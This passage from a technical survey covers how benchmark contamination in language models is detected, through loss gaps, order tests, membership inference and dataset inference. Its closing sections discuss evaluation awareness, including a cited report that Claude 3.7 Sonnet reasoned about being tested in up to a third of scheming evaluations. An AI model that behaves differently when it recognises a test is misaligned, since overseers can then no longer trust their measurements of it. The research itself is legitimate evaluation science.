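Δ₁ = loss on the test set − loss on the reference set

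Δ₂ = loss on the test set − loss on the training set

| Model | Test | Training | Reference | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-13B | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.14 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.29 | −0.51 | 0.39 |

A large Δ₂, such as the 0.61 for Qwen-14B, suggests that the model trained on the GSM8K training set or close copies of it. An easier training set could also produce a gap, but Δ₂ was −0.01 for six of the 14 models, so the training and test sets seem about equally hard. Training on the official training set does not reveal the test answers, but it makes comparisons less fair to models that did not train on it. Δ₂ is also weak evidence about whether test items leaked, because it would be close to zero if a model had memorized both sets equally well.

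A strongly negative Δ₁ suggests that test items leaked into the training data. Aquila2-34B's result is the most suspicious, and Wei and colleagues call it an anomaly that deserves further study. The reference set is a weak point because GPT-4, which wrote it, may phrase problems differently from the people who wrote GSM8K. A model that learned those people's style from GSM8K's training set could fit the test set better than the reference set without having been trained on any test items. This might explain Qwen-14B's smaller gap of −0.11. A model trained on a lot of GPT-4's writing might also fit the reference set unusually well, which would hide a leak.

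Neither difference measures how closely the test set resembles the training data. Skywork-13B had a loss of about 1.0 on all three sets, well below LLaMA-13B's, probably because its developers had added a training stage with science and mathematics text. Such training can change a score greatly without any leak of test data. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues further trained a partly trained model on a billion tokens of this kind of text. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 6.9% to 40.7%, while its loss on ordinary English web text rose from 1.86 to 2.09.

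People can also write the reference set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares accuracy on GSM8K with accuracy on GSM1k, a new set written to match it. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did better on GSM8K for almost every release and size. Models with a larger accuracy gap also tended to assign the GSM8K test set a higher likelihood, which suggests that some of it had leaked into their training data. The trend had five clear outliers, however, and training on similar problems could also raise the likelihood.

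### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, need no reference set. They join the benchmark's examples into one long text in their published order and compute its log-likelihood under the model. They then shuffle the examples and compute it again. Every version contains the same examples, so their difficulty and style cannot explain a consistently higher log-likelihood for the published order. But a model that has memorized the file will predict each example better when it follows the same example as in the file.

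If the examples are exchangeable and the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled orders. The p-value therefore comes from the same formula as in other permutation tests, including the added 1. To get very small p-values without billions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues also divide the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring examples. Within each block, they subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version assumes independent examples, and its false-alarm rate is only approximately correct.

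Researchers tried both versions of the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten benchmark files mixed in. Both versions detected all seven files that appeared ten or more times, and the block version gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. Neither detected any of the three files that appeared once. In further runs, the tests became reliable at around four copies.

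Exchangeability can fail in a real benchmark. If a file's questions are numbered or grouped by similarity, a model may assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders without having seen it in training. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as a control. They excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which was released before MMLU.

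Across five models and eight benchmarks, the clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Correcting for multiple testing across the 38 results in the table would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0013, so this result is borderline.

For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the order test gave a p-value of 0.507, although the Mistral family did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. These results are compatible because the test is designed to detect a copy of the whole file, so it can miss test problems that appeared in the training data in another order, in paraphrase or scattered across web pages. A benchmark can also match the training data very closely without any contamination, in which case the test should detect nothing.

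### When a newer text looks like an unseen one

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a particular text was a "member" of a model's training data. The simplest method, or "attack", classifies texts with a low loss as members. Other attacks correct for how hard each text is to predict, either by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size or by subtracting the loss under a second model. These corrections closely resemble those that Serrà et al. and Ren et al. used for images.

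To evaluate a membership inference attack, researchers need members (texts the model was trained on) and non-members from the same distribution. Otherwise the attack may be detecting some other difference between the two groups. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took both groups from the Pile, a public text collection with its own held-out test set. The best attack on the largest model they studied, which had 12 billion parameters, achieved an AUROC of only 0.579 (0.5 is chance) on Wikipedia articles.

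They then replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onward, while the members dated from before March 2020. The AUROC of the same attack on the same model rose to 0.796 because the newer articles contained newer names and topics, which made them harder to predict. The attack worked quite well as a test of whether the two groups of articles differ, but the higher AUROC was not evidence of better membership inference, since the model had not memorized any more of its training data.

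Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found similar problems in eight published evaluation datasets. They distinguished members from non-members with "blind" methods that don't use the model at all, such as checking dates or training a classifier on word counts. The table shows the percentage of members that each method correctly identified when the percentage of non-members wrongly flagged as members was held fixed.

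| Dataset | Non-members wrongly flagged | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month apart | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onward. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members. arXiv papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker for final versions of papers at a computer vision conference.

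The blind method's lead on the arXiv papers is too small to mean much. But a blind method that does better than chance casts doubt on an evaluation even if it doesn't outperform the attacks, because an attack could beat chance for the same reason, without detecting any trace of training. The attacks might still detect some real traces, but these datasets cannot show how much.

### Matched texts

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, only moves the date boundary and so probably has the same flaw. *WildTrace* (2026) found that a membership score separated mathematics problems from general questions with an AUROC of 0.95 and from coding tasks with an AUROC of 0.88, even though all the texts were non-members.

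A better design uses the order of a model's training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a copy of a model saved partway through training. Texts used in training before that point are members, and texts used later are non-members. Both come from the same distribution, so they don't need to be matched.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead selected members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. A blind classifier based on word counts had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text. This is reassuring, but the classifier was unlikely to find much because the selection had already matched word frequencies. Members and non-members could still differ in word order or reasoning.

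The best of 18 attacks had an average AUROC of only 0.68. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members with non-members, the AUROC of the plain loss on web pages about mathematics rose by 0.29, while that of the loss corrected for compressed size fell by 0.31. A shift between members and non-members can therefore make an attack look worse as well as better.

GSM8K was an exception to the weak results. The more effective attacks distinguished its training problems from its test problems with an average AUROC of 0.88, and the best attack reached 0.99 on the largest model. This supports reading a large Δ₂ as a sign of training.

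Stronger attacks have not done much better on ordinary web text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used an attack that requires training many reference models. The attack beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

### From single texts to whole datasets

A two-sample test can combine weak evidence from many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compares a suspect dataset with a validation set that the model cannot have seen. The method computes several membership scores for every text and uses part of the data to learn how to weight them. A t-test on the remaining texts then checks whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the validation texts do. With 1,000 texts from each part of the Pile, the p-values for training data were always below the chosen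 threshold of 0.1.

This is a two-sample test in which the model supplies the scores, so it also rejects if the suspect texts are merely easier or more familiar. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found many false positives on blog posts, because different posts cover different topics. It warns that a writer could make an innocent company look guilty by supplying unusual validation texts.

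Its remedy is to generate the validation set. The method trains a language model on part of the suspect dataset, then uses it to write new endings for the remaining texts. It then trains one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another that also uses the audited model's membership scores. The method flags the audited model only if these scores improve the classification, so an ordinary difference between real and generated text should not be enough to flag it.

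In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested both methods and a third, CoDeC, on 25 models. CoDeC checks whether a model predicts an example better after seeing others from the same dataset, which should help less if the model was trained on the dataset. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one experiment with four parts of the Pile, the original method was right 28 times out of 32, CoDeC 16 times and the method with generated text 12 times. Always giving the same answer would have been right 16 times.

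The original method did worse on real benchmarks. It indicated that all three OLMo 2 models tested had trained on the training sets of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, although none had. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the official training and test sets differ in difficulty or style, much like those of the image dataset SVHN.

The method with generated text failed for a different reason. A generator trained on 2,000 texts was so poor that a classifier could tell real endings from generated ones using the text alone, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Training the generator on nearly all the available text lowered the AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.57 and raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23, but most benchmarks are too small to train a generator that good.

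Anyone using dataset inference should therefore first run a blind two-sample test on the suspect and validation texts. If the test detects a difference, a small p-value from dataset inference is not good evidence that the model was trained on the suspect texts. The evidence is better if the test detects no difference, though the test may have missed one that the language model can detect.

### Telling evaluations from real use

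As with images, a test set's resemblance to deployment data matters more than its resemblance to training data. Several studies test whether language models can tell evaluations from real use, mainly to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The results also measure how much the tests differ from real use, with the language model as the classifier.

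In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the corresponding human figure as about 0.92.

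Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 413 evaluation transcripts, 333 deployment transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest had the highest AUROC. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models are better at telling evaluation from deployment.

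An AUROC of *a* implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)). For an AUROC of 0.89, the minimum distance is about 0.53, so some kind of transcript must be at least 53 percentage points more common in one set than in the other. However, Li and colleagues say the deployment transcripts, which came from public sources, are unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

Some of the difference may also come from which model wrote the replies, rather than from testing. In an experiment where six models rated one another's conversations with users, all six scored those with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use on average. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores among deployment transcripts. If the evaluation transcripts come from one model and the deployment transcripts from others, a classifier can tell them apart partly by recognizing the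 model.

A classifier can also use format as a shortcut. Devbunova trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests. She then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the casually worded evaluation prompts.

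When the training data included both formats for both contexts, these figures changed to 7.2% and 100%. This may show that the model represents the context separately from the format. But all the casual evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A high AUROC shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it makes this distinction unprompted or behaves differently when it does. Probes have a similar limit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) points out that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

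There is also evidence that some models raise the question of whether they are being tested, even when no one asks. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of test runs for scheming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

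Testing whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour requires changing the cues while keeping the task the same. Li and colleagues cite several similar experiments, in which altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. One could also rewrite a benchmark's prompts to look like ordinary requests and compare the model's behaviour on both versions.

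The AUROC is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Suppose that 20% of the test prompts contain an unmistakable sign of testing and the rest look exactly like real requests. The AUROC is only 0.6, but a model that behaves well whenever it sees the sign could distort a fifth of the results. Another model might reach an AUROC of 0.95 yet behave the same way in testing and real use.
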